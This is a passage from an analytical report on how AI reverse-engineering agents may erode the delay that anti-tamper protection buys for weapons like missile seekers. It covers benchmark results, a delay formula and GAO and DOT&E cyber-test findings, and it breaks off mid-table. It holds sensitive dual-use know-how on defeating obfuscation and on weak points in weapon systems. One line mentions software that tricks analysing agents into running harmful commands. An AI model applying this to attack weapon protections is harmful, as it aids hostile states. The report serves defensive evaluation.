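In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why agents fail. They tested nine of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 models on 88 puzzles, again with tools for running programs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, solving 62 percent, and GPT-5.3 Codex did worst, with 45 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93 percent of the 27 puzzles from a competition for school students, but 48 percent of the 61 harder ones from university-run competitions.

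The researchers divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file to producing the right answer, and recorded which stages each run reached. On the harder puzzles, failed runs did the early work about as well as successful ones, but only 46 percent of them recognised the program's main algorithm, compared with 76 percent of successful runs. Next, 19 percent of failed runs and 49 percent of successful ones stated exactly what conditions a correct answer had to meet. A language model judged these stages, and it agreed with a human expert on 88 percent of the judgements they both made. When it erred, it usually gave too little credit.

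Successful runs also moved from reading the program to writing a script that computed the answer, while failed runs tended to repeat commands and reread the same code.

Extra resources helped only a little. Raising the spending limit from $3 to $5 per puzzle let Claude Opus 4.7 solve 14 percent of the puzzles it had failed, and telling GPT-5.3 Codex to persist let it solve 10 to 15 percent of the failed puzzles on which it had stopped early. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lack competence, not resources. Their best evidence is that 72 percent of the puzzles solved by any of the four prompting methods were solved by all of them. Still, two dollars is a small increase, and each model made only one attempt per puzzle with each method. A laboratory trying to analyse a missile seeker's software could afford thousands of attempts.

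Some puzzles were also solvable without much understanding. On the school puzzles, successful runs skipped many of the stages, and Claude Opus 4.7 could give the exact answer to 7.4 percent of these puzzles from the description alone. No model could do this for the harder puzzles. When the researchers renamed puzzles that a model had already solved, the three models they tested failed on 8 to 30 percent of the harder ones. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the models partly depend on familiar cues. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since a model that solves a puzzle once will not always solve it again, even if nothing is renamed. Neither kind of familiarity would help much with a secret algorithm, unless it resembles a textbook method.

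### How much does obfuscation slow them?

The most pessimistic result for agents comes from models that are now old. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) obfuscated a single 15-line function with false branches, disguised arithmetic and flattening, which hides the order of a program's steps. They gave the disassembled code to eight commercial models available in March 2025 and recorded how much expert help each one needed.

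Without help, Claude 3.7 Sonnet removed the false branches, and GPT-4.5, o1 and Grok 3 undid the flattening. The disguised arithmetic was harder, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed hints. When the researchers combined the three techniques, all eight models failed, and five made errors so basic that an expert would have had to start again.

Tkachenko and colleagues work for Promon, a company that sells software protection, so the finding suits their employer. The test was also limited because the models had only the text of the code, with no tools for running it or checking their reasoning. Analysts at the security company Quarkslab had earlier undone the same protections on the same function, using software that treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for them. That took a lot of manual effort, but an AI agent could use this kind of software too.

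CrackMeBench tested agents on that kind of software, and four of its generated programs used protections a weapon designer might choose. The table shows how many seconds each model took to solve them, with an unprotected program for comparison.

| Protection | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the password is stored as plain text | 44 | 34 | 30 |
| Misleading branches | 134 | Failed | Failed |
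| Checks for a debugger and for slow running | 92 | Failed | Failed |
| Data that stays encrypted until the program runs | 91 | 258 | Failed |
| Instructions for a small made-up processor | 69 | 167 | Failed |

GPT-5.5 took one and a half to three times as long on the protected programs, which is a very small delay. The two weaker models often ran out of time. But each program had only about 40 lines of source code and one main protection, and the agent just had to find a password. Someone who wants to learn how the seeker recognises decoys would have to understand the code that does it, which takes more than finding an input the program accepts.

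Obfuscation also affects the search for flaws. In tests reported in *Digital Camouflage* (2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reliably found flaws in ordinary C code, and simple rewriting often failed to mislead them. Obfuscation during compilation consistently misled them, causing them to misjudge functions both with and without flaws. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

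Radey and colleagues, who reviewed existing research without running new experiments, explain that the evidence is thin because many studies leave out obfuscated programs, which agents handle badly. They cite an earlier finding that false branches and flattening each cut a specialised decompiling model's success by more than 70 percent. They also expect designers to start writing obfuscation specifically for agents. A program could include long chains of pointless steps to use up an agent's time, or shut down when a response takes too long, since agents pause to reason between commands. It could also contain material that tricks an agent into running harmful commands on the laboratory's own computer.

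Most of those are predictions. None of these studies measured how many hours good obfuscation adds when a strong model with proper tools works on a program of realistic size, which is the basic number a weapon designer would want.

### From puzzles to device firmware

Real firmware is much bigger than a puzzle. A home router's firmware image can contain hundreds or thousands of files, and a flaw may depend on a setting in one file and a mistake in another. An AI agent working alone tends to lose track of what it found earlier.

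*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FirmHive, a system in which any AI agent can create others and give each a part of its task. For example, an agent looking through a folder can assign a file to a second agent, which can assign a function to a third. The researchers asked FirmHive to find complete routes by which outside input could reach a dangerous operation. A typical firmware image needed about 250 agents, and the average run took 2.3 hours and processed 17 million tokens (word fragments).

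Zhang and colleagues ran FirmHive with DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model from 2025, on a public collection of device firmware. It raised 1,802 alerts, compared with 1,109 and 644 from two conventional analysis tools. Their summary calls FirmHive's alerts vulnerabilities, but most are unconfirmed. They checked a random 200 of the alerts that FirmHive had accepted as genuine and confirmed 142, or 71 percent. If that rate holds for the rest, about 1,280 are real. Of 100 alerts that FirmHive had rejected, 26 also turned out to be real. Some of the flaws require an attacker who is already on the device's network with a valid login. In addition, 404 of the alerts concerned uncompiled material such as web pages and scripts.

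FirmHive raised an average of 37 alerts per image, while a single agent with the same model and tools raised only about one. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash made little difference on a sample of ten images. For this kind of search, organising the agents well mattered far more than choosing among models of that generation. This seems to conflict with the conclusion in *Reveree* that more resources barely help, but the tasks are different. Searching thousands of files for common mistakes is easy to divide among many agents, while working out one unfamiliar algorithm may not be.

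Size also limits agents that read everything at once. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 ordinary Windows and Linux programs and found that the share too large for a million-token context window ranged from 1.9 percent of Linux system programs to 39.1 percent of Windows applications. Disassembled code takes up about twice as much room as decompiled code. A whole fighter's millions of lines of software would be far too large. A missile seeker's software might fit, particularly if the analysts already know which part they want.

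### Why source code is easier

Language models depend on the names, comments and structure in source code. According to the review of earlier work in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026), even models that write working code rely on names and memorised patterns, which becomes apparent when those cues change. Anyone with the source code can also rebuild the program with extra checks that report certain errors as soon as they happen.

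Doria and colleagues changed IDA Pro so that it returned the original source code whenever an agent asked for decompiled code. Scores across the nine models rose by an average of 0.80 points on the protocol program and 0.58 on the file program. The three strongest models understood these small programs about equally well either way, but with source code they looked at 65 percent of the functions in the protocol program instead of 89 percent, and 33 percent instead of 73 percent in the file program. Reading less should matter more on large programs, where an agent can't look at everything.

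Much of the news about AI systems finding software flaws concerns open-source programs. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the competing systems found and repaired flaws in source code. Results from a contest like that probably overstate what the same systems could do with a binary, and they don't show whether the systems could get the binary out of a chip.

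### The tests are behind the models

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, both stronger overall. The firmware results and the worst obfuscation results come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they are best read as a minimum for what a laboratory could do now.

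It is unclear how much better the new models are at this work. A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it will do. In *Reveree*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11 percentage points more puzzles than Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.4 solved six points fewer than the older GPT-5, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, slightly outperformed the full-sized version. Rankings also change between tests, since David and Gervais found Claude Opus 4.7 well behind GPT-5.5. However, Kimi K2 solved only five of 12 tiny programs in David and Gervais's test, published in May 2026, and by October its successor was matching the best people on Doria and colleagues' programs. The tests are different, but the jump is large enough that a designer shouldn't assume that models will still fail where they failed last year.

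### What nobody has tested

None of these studies used firmware from a weapon or anything much like one. CrackMeBench used only Linux programs for the most common type of desktop and server processor, and David and Gervais list firmware among the things they would like to add. The image collection that FirmHive searched came from consumer devices, and its makers acknowledge that it may under-represent rare processors and proprietary formats. FirmHive also starts by listing folders and files, but a seeker's firmware may be a single block of code with no files.

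A decompiler may not support an unusual processor, which leaves the agent with disassembled code. Doria and colleagues found that giving models a complete disassembly did not reliably improve their scores, whereas a complete decompilation often did. If the disassembler doesn't support the processor either, someone has to build one that does. A well-funded laboratory could do that, perhaps with an AI's help, but no study has tried it. With field-programmable gate arrays, the secret can be a circuit design, so there may be no program in the usual sense.

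Dynamic analysis, which means studying software as it runs, is the other large gap. A seeker's software relies on measurements arriving from a real sensor at exact intervals, and it may stop or behave differently if they are late or make no sense. Analysts usually deal with missing hardware by imitating it in software, but Radey and colleagues report that many small devices are notoriously hard to imitate. They knew of no work on agents reverse engineering such devices, and blamed this difficulty. FirmHive, which came out before their review, did examine device firmware, but only by reading the files, so their point still holds for dynamic analysis.

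Instead of imitating the hardware, a laboratory that has the missile could connect the real seeker to a test bench, feed it artificial signals, and let an agent control the equipment and read the results. The agent would have to work at the pace of the hardware, and some seekers would wear out or be destroyed. This arrangement probably matters most for anti-tamper, but there is no public measurement of how well it works.

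## How much does faster analysis shorten the delay that protection buys?

Suppose a missile's protection would normally keep its secret from a rival for six years, three of which the rival would spend analysing the software. With these invented figures, an AI that analysed the software ten times faster than people do would cut the delay to a little over three years. Even instant analysis would leave a delay of three years, because the rival also has to obtain the missile, get the software out of it and build something with what it learns.

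### Why designers aim for delay

Designers usually assume that a state laboratory with skilled people and no deadline will eventually defeat a captured missile's protection, so the protection has to last longer than the secret matters. Huber and Scott built this into the planning process they set out in 1999. Before choosing any technique, engineers estimate who would want the unprotected weapon's secrets, how they would get them and what the United States would lose. Then they compare how long an adversary would need with how long the technology will matter. Huber and Scott expected managers to trade the resulting requirement against cost, schedule and military usefulness.

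Later official statements mostly still describe protection in terms of time. The definition in the 2015 directive includes delay as well as prevention. The goal in an earlier edition of the Department of Defense instruction on critical program information was to "extend the operational effectiveness of military systems".

The program's 2024 mission statement sounds more ambitious. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's page *DoD Anti-Taper [sic] Executive Agent* (2024), the mission is to impede technology transfer, stop alteration and prevent countermeasures. The statement doesn't mention time, but it is one sentence long and the directive has not changed, so the aim is probably the same.

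Nobody has said publicly how long the protection in any weapon should last. *State of the Practice of Software Anti-Tamper* (Chaboya, 2007), a presentation from the Air Force's research laboratory, lists "How much protection is enough?" and "How long will it last?" as difficult questions.

### A formula for the delay

A simple formula shows what faster analysis would change:

T = access + extraction + analysis/s + use

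T is the time from when the missile enters service to when a rival can exploit its secret. The speed-up in analysis is s, so s = 10 means the rival does the analysis ten times faster than people could alone. The months below are invented and separate from the earlier invented figures for the Army and Navy missiles.

| Step | What the rival does | People only | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Buys, steals or recovers a missile | 6 | 6 |
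| Extraction | Gets readable software out of the seeker | 12 | 12 |
| Analysis | Works out how the seeker recognises decoys | 36 | 3.6 |
| Use | Designs, tests and issues a better decoy | 18 | 18 |
| Total | | 72 | 39.6 |

Suppose the Army replaces the seeker's algorithm every 60 months. With people only, the rival's new decoy arrives 12 months after the algorithm it was built to fool has been replaced. With analysis 10 times faster (s = 10), it arrives 20.4 months before the replacement, so the missile is compromised for about a third of the cycle. If analysis took no time, the decoy would still take 36 months, and the missile would be compromised for the remaining 24.

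The rival doesn't need anything like a tenfold speed-up to win this race. At s = 1.5 it finishes in exactly 60 months. Most of the gain also comes early, since doubling the speed of analysis saves 18 months, while going from ten times faster to a hundred saves only about three more. (Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate.)

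### Which protections keep their value

Faster analysis shortens the delay most where analysis was the longest step. A second missile might have a chip that is much harder to open but an algorithm that is simple once a laboratory can read it, and a countermeasure to it might need new hardware. Its steps take 6, 30, 6 and 30 months, for a total of 72 again. With s = 10 the total falls only to 66.6 months, and no speed-up in analysis can bring it below 66. The Army could have judged the two missiles equally well protected, but only the second is still safe for the whole 60-month cycle.

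The first missile's designers might respond with heavier obfuscation. If it took human analysts another 12 months to undo, it would delay a rival with s = 10 by only 1.2 months. To restore the 60-month delay this way, the designers would need obfuscation that took people another 204 months, or 17 years, to undo. A better coating or sensor that added 20.4 months to extraction would have the same effect. Physical extraction is the longest step that anti-tamper can lengthen. The rival's use step is longer, at 18 months, but a missile designer can do little about how fast another country builds decoys.

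This comparison assumes that obfuscation slows people and AI agents in the same proportion. Obfuscation that confused agents in particular would reduce the speedup s, and cutting s from 10 to 2 would add 14.4 months, for a total of 54 months. That is a larger gain than making the code more tedious to read would give, but it depends on agents staying confused, and the tests so far are too small to show that they would.

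Encryption works differently. Huber and Scott reproduced a 1997 newspaper's estimates of how long it takes to break a code by trying every key:

| Key length in bits | Time to break |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2 seconds |
| 56 | 35 hours |
| 64 | 1 year |
| 80 | 70,000 years |

The times are long out of date, but the pattern holds because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. Four extra bits outweigh a tenfold gain in search speed, and an AI that reads code quickly doesn't try keys any faster. A laboratory facing a long key therefore looks for the key inside the chip, or for a design mistake like the one behind Starbleed. Both are part of extraction, so good encryption forces attackers to work on the step where faster reading helps least.

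### Ten weapons at once

The example so far gives the rival only one missile to study. A state that follows US weapons closely will have several kinds, and perhaps only one group of analysts good enough for the hardest software. Suppose it obtains ten different weapons in the first six months, all with the invented figures above and the same 60-month cycle. If the group studies them one at a time, it finishes the tenth after 33 years.

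| How the rival works | Weapons it can exploit within 60 months |
|---|---|
| People analyse one weapon at a time | 0 |
| Analysis is ten times faster, one weapon at a time | 6 |
| Copies of the AI analyse all ten at once | 10 |
| The same, but one laboratory extracts the software from one weapon at a time | 2 |

Faster analysis helps a rival much more than the 32.4 months saved on one weapon suggests, because a laboratory can run more copies of an AI far more easily than it can train more experts. It would still need computing power, and people to check the results. But extraction could still hold the rival back. In the last row, the rival has unlimited analysis capacity but exploits only two weapons in time, because its laboratory needs 12 months to open each one.

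A rival also needs to understand an algorithm only once, even if several weapons use it. Shared protections have the same weakness, which Chaboya called "break once run everywhere". He wanted protections that resist repeated and automated attacks.

Analysis that needs less expert time may also change which weapons a rival studies. When expert time is scarce, an old radar may not be worth three years of it. If most of the work needs only computing time, the rival can study the radar as well, and may find an algorithm that a newer weapon still uses. A low threat rating based on lack of interest could therefore become outdated even if the rival's intentions stay the same.

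### How far to trust the formula

The steps overlap in practice. A rival could start designing its decoy halfway through the analysis, once it understood the general method. People working this way would finish in 54 months, which is already less than the 60-month cycle. With s = 10 they would finish in 37.8 months, so the AI would save 16.2 months instead of 32.4. The formula may therefore exaggerate both how safe the missile was without AI and how much AI would change. The steps can also repeat, for example when analysts find that part of the algorithm is on a second chip and the laboratory has to go back for it.

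Applying a single speed-up to all of analysis is also too simple. Chaboya counted understanding as a separate step from analysis. Suppose that 24 of the 36 months go on reading code and the other 12 on running the seeker on a test bench, where the hardware limits the speed. If s = 10 applies only to the reading, the total is 50.4 months, and no value of s can bring it below 48. The rival still finishes before the algorithm changes, but with much less time to spare.

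Nobody has published a value of s for weapon software. On two small programs, the best agents Doria and colleagues tested were 4.2 and 7.2 times faster than skilled people. Those values would give totals of 44.6 and 41 months, but extrapolating from an hour's work to a three-year project is little better than a guess. Pentagon leaders say staff with AI agents do weeks of work in hours, according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026). That suggests a larger speed-up, but it is the leaders' own account and doesn't concern missile seekers.

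The real value of s could also be small. Seeker software may run on an unusual processor, and a laboratory may lose months following findings that an agent invented. If s stayed below 1.5, the first missile would remain protected. Whether s is 5 or 50 hardly matters for that missile, because the rival would defeat its protection in time either way. A designer mostly needs to know whether s is above the break-even point, which depends on the weapon.

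The value of s can also change during the work. Suppose people have spent 18 months on the analysis when an AI with s = 10 becomes available. They finish the other half in 1.8 months, and the total is 55.8 months. The Army would have fielded the missile with a sound estimate of 72 months and still lost the race, even though nothing about the missile had changed. Weapons that stay in service for 30 years will face this problem repeatedly.

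The 36-month minimum holds only if the other steps stay as slow as they are now, and AI may speed those up too. Researchers already automate part of the search for flaws in chips, as in JustSTART, though opening a chip without destroying it still takes equipment and spare missiles. Simulation might speed up decoy design. If extraction and use each took half as long and s were 10, the total would be 24.6 months.

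The time for use also depends on what the rival wants. In Huber and Scott's story, the enemy could easily update its jammers once it had the missile's software. If that took six months instead of 18, the total would be exactly 60 months with people only and 27.6 with s = 10. A rival that wanted to manufacture the missile might need 60 months to set up production, for a total of 114 months with people only and 81.6 with the AI, both well beyond the upgrade cycle. Faster analysis is therefore a bigger threat to secrets that help a rival defeat a weapon than to secrets that help it build one. This is consistent with how long China took to get a good engine for its copied fighter.

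### Can defenders use the same tools?

The Army could use the same AI to test the protection on its own missile before anyone else has the missile, as part of the independent evaluation it already has to arrange. Evaluators could give an agent the protected software, record how long it takes to find the algorithm, and repeat the test with a different protection. This would begin to answer Chaboya's question about how long protection lasts. He suggested measuring this with teams of friendly attackers, and an AI would let evaluators run many more such attacks than they could staff with people.

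Defenders know the protected algorithm, so they can tell at once whether an agent's account of it is right, while a foreign laboratory has to test that account. They can also run the agent against a design before it is final, when a weakness costs far less to fix.

AI could also help defenders vary the protection. Chaboya listed diversity among the main techniques and expected automatically changing protections to become more common. If each batch of missiles had differently obfuscated software, an automated attack on one batch would not work unchanged on the next. However, this variation does more to hinder extraction of the algorithm than to protect it once a rival has extracted it. If every batch recognises decoys in the same way, a rival that understands one batch can design a decoy against them all.

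An evaluator testing a missile in 2026 can use only the tools of that year, but a laboratory that obtains the missile in 2036 will have better ones. The evaluators' result, minus a margin for later tools, is best read as the longest the protection is likely to hold. Chaboya described how the developer of XProtector, a commercial protection product, replaced it with one that took a different approach after researchers repeatedly published ways to break it. A software company can change the protection in its next release, but missiles already abroad will still have the old protection.

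There is no public account of anti-tamper evaluators using AI agents. They have probably had the opportunity, because the department has offered agents to its staff since December 2025. Defense One reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees anti-tamper, called that rollout a "tremendous success".

Better testing cannot protect a missile that is already in a rival's laboratory. It could help protect missiles that allies hold if the allies install an update, but an ally that wanted to study the old version may have kept a copy. In that case, installing new protection around the same algorithm would waste money. The Army would have to change the algorithm. A rival that obtained the new version could then compare it with the old one and concentrate on the differences, so its second analysis would probably be much shorter than its first.

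For weapons already abroad, AI may be most useful for shortening the upgrade cycle. If the Army replaced the algorithm every 36 months instead of every 60, the rival in the first example could not finish in time, however fast its analysis, if its other steps took the same time. AI could help write the new algorithm and test it in simulation. But the Army would still have to fly the missile against real targets and get the update to every ally that owns the missile, and these steps are as hard to speed up as the rival's work on the chip.

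## Does anti-tamper protect a weapon against a cyberattack?

Anti-tamper mostly does not protect a weapon against a cyberattack. It slows down people who hold a weapon and want its secrets, but a network attacker can take control of a weapon without learning those secrets. Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers used guessed passwords and free software from the internet to take over weapons under development. Anti-tamper may help indirectly, by making it harder to search a captured weapon for flaws, but no public test appears to have measured how much.

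### Two protections for two kinds of attacker

Woods set out two objectives in the 2022 briefing. Anti-tamper serves the first, which is to keep the US technical advantage. The second is "mission resilience", meaning the weapon still does its job when somebody tries to sabotage it.

Programs run a separate analysis for each objective. For anti-tamper, engineers ask what the United States would lose if a rival learned how a part works. For mission components, they grade the effect of a part's failure on four levels, from total mission failure to negligible. Anything that defends a critical component also counts as critical. The chip that holds the keys to the missile's seeker could be on both lists, because it guards a secret and the missile would fail if somebody corrupted it.

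| | Anti-tamper | Cybersecurity and cyber resilience |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Technology that a rival would want to copy or counter | Data, control of the weapon, and its ability to finish a mission |
| Against whom | People with the weapon on a bench, usually outside US control | People who reach it through a network, a radio link, maintenance equipment or a user's account |
| When it matters | After a sale, a loss or a capture | From development until retirement, including in combat |
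| How evaluators test it | They check the protected parts, then the whole system, against the anti-tamper plan | They try to break in, and watch whether operators notice, respond and recover |
| What counts as success | The secret stops mattering before anyone extracts it | The mission continues |

Designers who work on cyber resilience assume that some attacks will succeed. They identify the parts a weapon can't do without and give them spares or extra protection, so that the weapon keeps working, perhaps with fewer functions. A pilot can't shut down an infected aircraft in flight to repair it, as an office could with a server.

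Anti-tamper can conflict with resilience, because a tamper response protects a secret by making the device useless, while resilience requires the device to keep working.

Anti-tamper can succeed by delaying a laboratory, but delay helps much less against a cyberattack. One Pentagon test official thought he learned very little from the time needed to break a password. A determined adversary could spend months or years on a weapon, so a password that lasts a few days is hardly better than one that lasts a few hours. Access to a weapon also stays useful until somebody fixes the vulnerability, and an attacker may want to save it for a war.

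### Strong in one, weak in the other

Suppose the Army's missile has the best anti-tamper protection available. Its software stays encrypted in storage, and opening the housing erases the keys. The launcher, however, runs on an ordinary computer that still has its factory password. An attacker logs in as an operator and sends the missile to the wrong place, or stops it from launching. The anti-tamper protection doesn't prevent this, because nobody has tampered with the seeker, which decrypts and runs its software as usual.

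The older Navy missile from the earlier example has the opposite problem. It has no network connection and takes its instructions over a cable from the ship, so a remote attacker has few ways in. But nothing protects its processor, and a laboratory that buys one can read the algorithm in a few months.

Few weapons are completely isolated. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers, though several program officials believed their weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct connection to the internet. A missile's seeker also takes in outside signals, and software that handles them badly could be open to attack even if nobody can read its code.

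Weak cyber defences can also defeat anti-tamper protection. GAO reported that one test team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data from a weapon system, but did not describe the data. If a rival copied the seeker's unencrypted software that way, it would have the secret without needing to obtain a missile.

Anti-tamper and cybersecurity also overlap when an attacker has physical access. The Pentagon distinguishes insiders, who have an account and access to the equipment, from "near-siders", who can reach the equipment but have no account, such as a visitor touring a ship. One weapon in GAO's review kept remote users out but not insiders or near-siders. Anti-tamper might stop a near-sider who has to open a sealed box, but it would not stop one who finds an unlocked terminal or plugs into a port that the maintenance crew uses every day.

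### What testers did to weapons under development

GAO had audited anti-tamper twice before it published this review, its first on the cybersecurity of weapons that the department was buying. GAO read test reports on selected weapons and interviewed officials from nine programs. Between 2012 and 2017, testers found mission-threatening flaws in nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing. GAO did not name the weapons. Its examples come from individual systems, and programs may have fixed some of the flaws before US forces received the weapons.

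In the best-known example, two testers got into a weapon system in one hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data.

The testers used fairly simple tools. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software with the default password unchanged, so testers looked it up online. One system properly limited each user to certain functions, but its parts sent each other unencrypted messages. An ordinary user could read an administrator's password in those messages and log in with it. Sometimes scanning a system, a basic first step for most attackers, shut parts of it down, and one team had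 to stop a test for safety reasons.

Operators often did not notice:

- One team worked for several weeks without anyone detecting it.
- Another was deliberately "noisy", and operators still missed it.
- One system's intrusion alarm worked properly, but it was always red, so its users had stopped paying attention.
- When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one, because the system often crashed for no known reason.

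Noticing an attack did not always help the operators. In one test, they saw the test team's intrusion and tried to block it, but the team easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the weapon.

Programs were also slow to fix known flaws. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but it had not been implemented, which they blamed on the contractor. Another test team exploited ten flaws that earlier testers had reported.

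Some delay in installing software fixes is reasonable. Officials from one program said they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, but fully testing one could take months, since a bad fix could bring down an aircraft. Some weapons can receive fixes only when they return to particular bases.

The testers got in through user accounts, messages and settings, none of which anti-tamper covers. Nothing in the test descriptions suggests that they had to defeat a coating, open a chip or work out an unfamiliar algorithm. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2013 that the department took great care over its weapons' hardware but gave less attention to the computer systems inside and around them.

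### Did the testers know too much?

Some program officials thought the tests were unrealistic. Officials in one program complained that testers had more information and access than an adversary would get, and officials in another complained that testers had asked for details of the design. If a real attacker would have to start without such help, the tests will make the weapon look weaker than it is.

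The Pentagon's test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this. They told GAO that testers have limits on time and money that an adversary doesn't, and that the extra information helps them imitate more capable attackers. Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Testers generally did not test industrial control systems, although ships, for example, use them to run engines and fire suppression. In one case they could not test the contractor's network, which the weapon relied on.

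The answer is mostly convincing. An attacker can try a default password without a design file, so the easiest attacks would have worked for an outsider too. Some of the officials who were confident about their systems worked on programs that had not had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials at one agency could point only to a list of security measures, which GAO's examples show is weak evidence that a system is secure.

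The complaint that testers knew too much would be fairer if anti-tamper kept attackers from learning a weapon's design by taking one apart. GAO noted that advanced attackers may use espionage to learn a target in detail and then design a more damaging attack. They can also learn from a captured missile. If its software is easy to extract, analysts can search the binary for mistakes and try out attacks on their own copy. Encrypted software and a well-protected key would prevent this, at least for a while.

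Anti-tamper helps less when a weapon uses commercial software, because attackers can study that software's flaws without obtaining the weapon. A rival might also break into a contractor's network and steal the details that anti-tamper is meant to hide. Even so, anti-tamper's indirect value should rise as programs fix passwords and close the easy routes, because attackers would then depend more on flaws in code written for that weapon.

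### Writing security into the contract

The department had begun to change its rules before GAO's review. Until around 2014, it put little emphasis on cybersecurity when buying weapons, and many weapons began without any high-level cybersecurity requirement. Test officials recalled that some programs tried to avoid cyber tests by arguing that they had no such requirement to meet. From 2014, the department issued or updated at least 15 policies and guides, which explicitly applied its cybersecurity rules to weapons. A 2015 change required weapons to keep their critical functions while under cyberattack. GAO thought it was too early to tell whether the changes were working.

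In March 2021, GAO published a review of how programs put cybersecurity requirements into contracts. Contractors generally build what the contract requires. In three of the five programs whose contracts GAO examined, the contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when they were awarded. Some contracts also lacked criteria for accepting the work or a way to check it. Only the Air Force had broad guidance on how to write such requirements.

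Anti-tamper has a similar history of programs asking for protection too late. In both fields, old weapons can also endanger new ones. In anti-tamper the danger comes from a secret the weapons share, while in cybersecurity it comes from a poorly defended computer that the newer weapon is connected to or needs to do its job.

### What more recent tests found

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports the results to Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025. The office assessed whether 12 systems could survive attack and judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not. The failures were mainly due to weaknesses against cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 percent) had passed.

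The rise from 30 to 50 percent is weak evidence that cyber defences improved. Twelve systems is a small sample, and they are different weapons from those in earlier years. Survivability also covers physical and electronic attacks, so a system can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its computers. Some networks and subsystems were also off limits to testers.

The office's cyber assessment program supplies better evidence. It pays for red teams, which imitate hostile hackers, to attack military networks during exercises, and it supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025. DOT&E reported that the red teams were finding it harder to get in and stay in. Unlike the weapon operators who had ignored a noisy intruder, Navy ships were reporting more incidents when red teams attacked them, which the office attributed to an embedded cyber defence team and responses planned in advance.

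The office also said the red teams needed more resources, which may explain some of their difficulty. It wants them to have better tools, including some that use AI. Most of this work concerned commands and their networks, so it can't show whether a typical weapon is harder to take over than it was in 2017.

In nine of the year's events, teams tested the physical security of guarded facilities, and at several they found weaknesses that would let an intruder go on to attack the computers inside. An intruder may be able to use equipment that is already running, with its keys loaded. Anti-tamper designed to protect a stolen device in a laboratory may do little to prevent this.

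GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, includes an example of the old problem of testing cybersecurity late. The Air Force plans to replace the B-52 bomber's engines, electrical power system and cockpit displays, and to hold two key cybersecurity tests after production starts. Pentagon guidance recommended holding them during development, because programs that find flaws late have less time and money to fix them. Program officials replied that their plan balances risk against urgency, and that flight tests will have run for 18 months before the first production aircraft is modified. This is one of the 104 programs GAO covered, so it shows only that the problem persists.

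### Fewer testers and fewer published results

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 46 people, about half the previous number. At the end of September the office still had 173 systems on its oversight list. In its annual report, the office called for recruiting and training people in cyberspace operations, software and AI, and announced a study of the expertise that the department's testers had lost in recent reductions.

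Outsiders can also see less of the results. In July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of the office's test reports from public view, saying adversaries could use AI to combine them. The concern is reasonable. One report may reveal little, but a reader who combines decades of remarks about a radar's reliability, a ship's software and a missile's failed tests could work out where US forces are weak. AI greatly reduces the work this takes, as it does for analyzing compiled software.

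The strongest argument against removing everything is that the department was already protecting its most sensitive findings by keeping them in classified reports and publishing the rest. GAO's 2018 review shows that this can work. GAO left out the names of the weapons, was deliberately vague about some examples and had the department check the text before release, yet the public still learned that testers could take over nearly any weapon they tried. Removing the reports also does nothing about copies that rivals have presumably already made. It mainly hurts people outside the government who used the reports to check whether a weapon worked, and members of Congress who relied on them.

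### What no public test has measured

Neither GAO's account of the 2012–2017 tests nor DOT&E's summary of its recent cyber assessments describes a test of whether anti-tamper stopped or slowed a cyberattack. Such a test may exist, since anti-tamper evaluations and many cyber results are classified. The weapons that testers took over may also have included one with strong anti-tamper, but GAO did not identify them.

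The department's division of work makes such a test less likely. Anti-tamper evaluators take a program's list of critical technology and report on how well it is protected. Cyber testers examine the ways into a system and assess how an attack would affect the mission. Both groups can do their jobs properly without asking whether protection that keeps a missile's technology secret for ten years also makes the missile harder to attack through its launcher.

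## Can an attacker set off a tamper response on purpose?

An attacker could, in principle, set off a tamper response on purpose. The response erases a device's secrets or disables the device when something triggers it, so anyone who can trigger it can disable the device. There seems to be no public case of an attacker doing this to a weapon, but that is weak evidence that it has never happened, because militaries keep such incidents secret and a crew might mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. One crew made that mistake when testers rebooted its system to imitate an attack.

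The harm depends mostly on whether the owner can undo the response and on how many weapons one trigger can reach.

### From a log entry to a wrecked chip

The table lists the main kinds of response from mildest to most severe, with the invented missile as the example. The United States does not publish which of these responses its conventional weapons use.

| Response | What the missile's seeker does | Who can undo it |
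|---|---|---|
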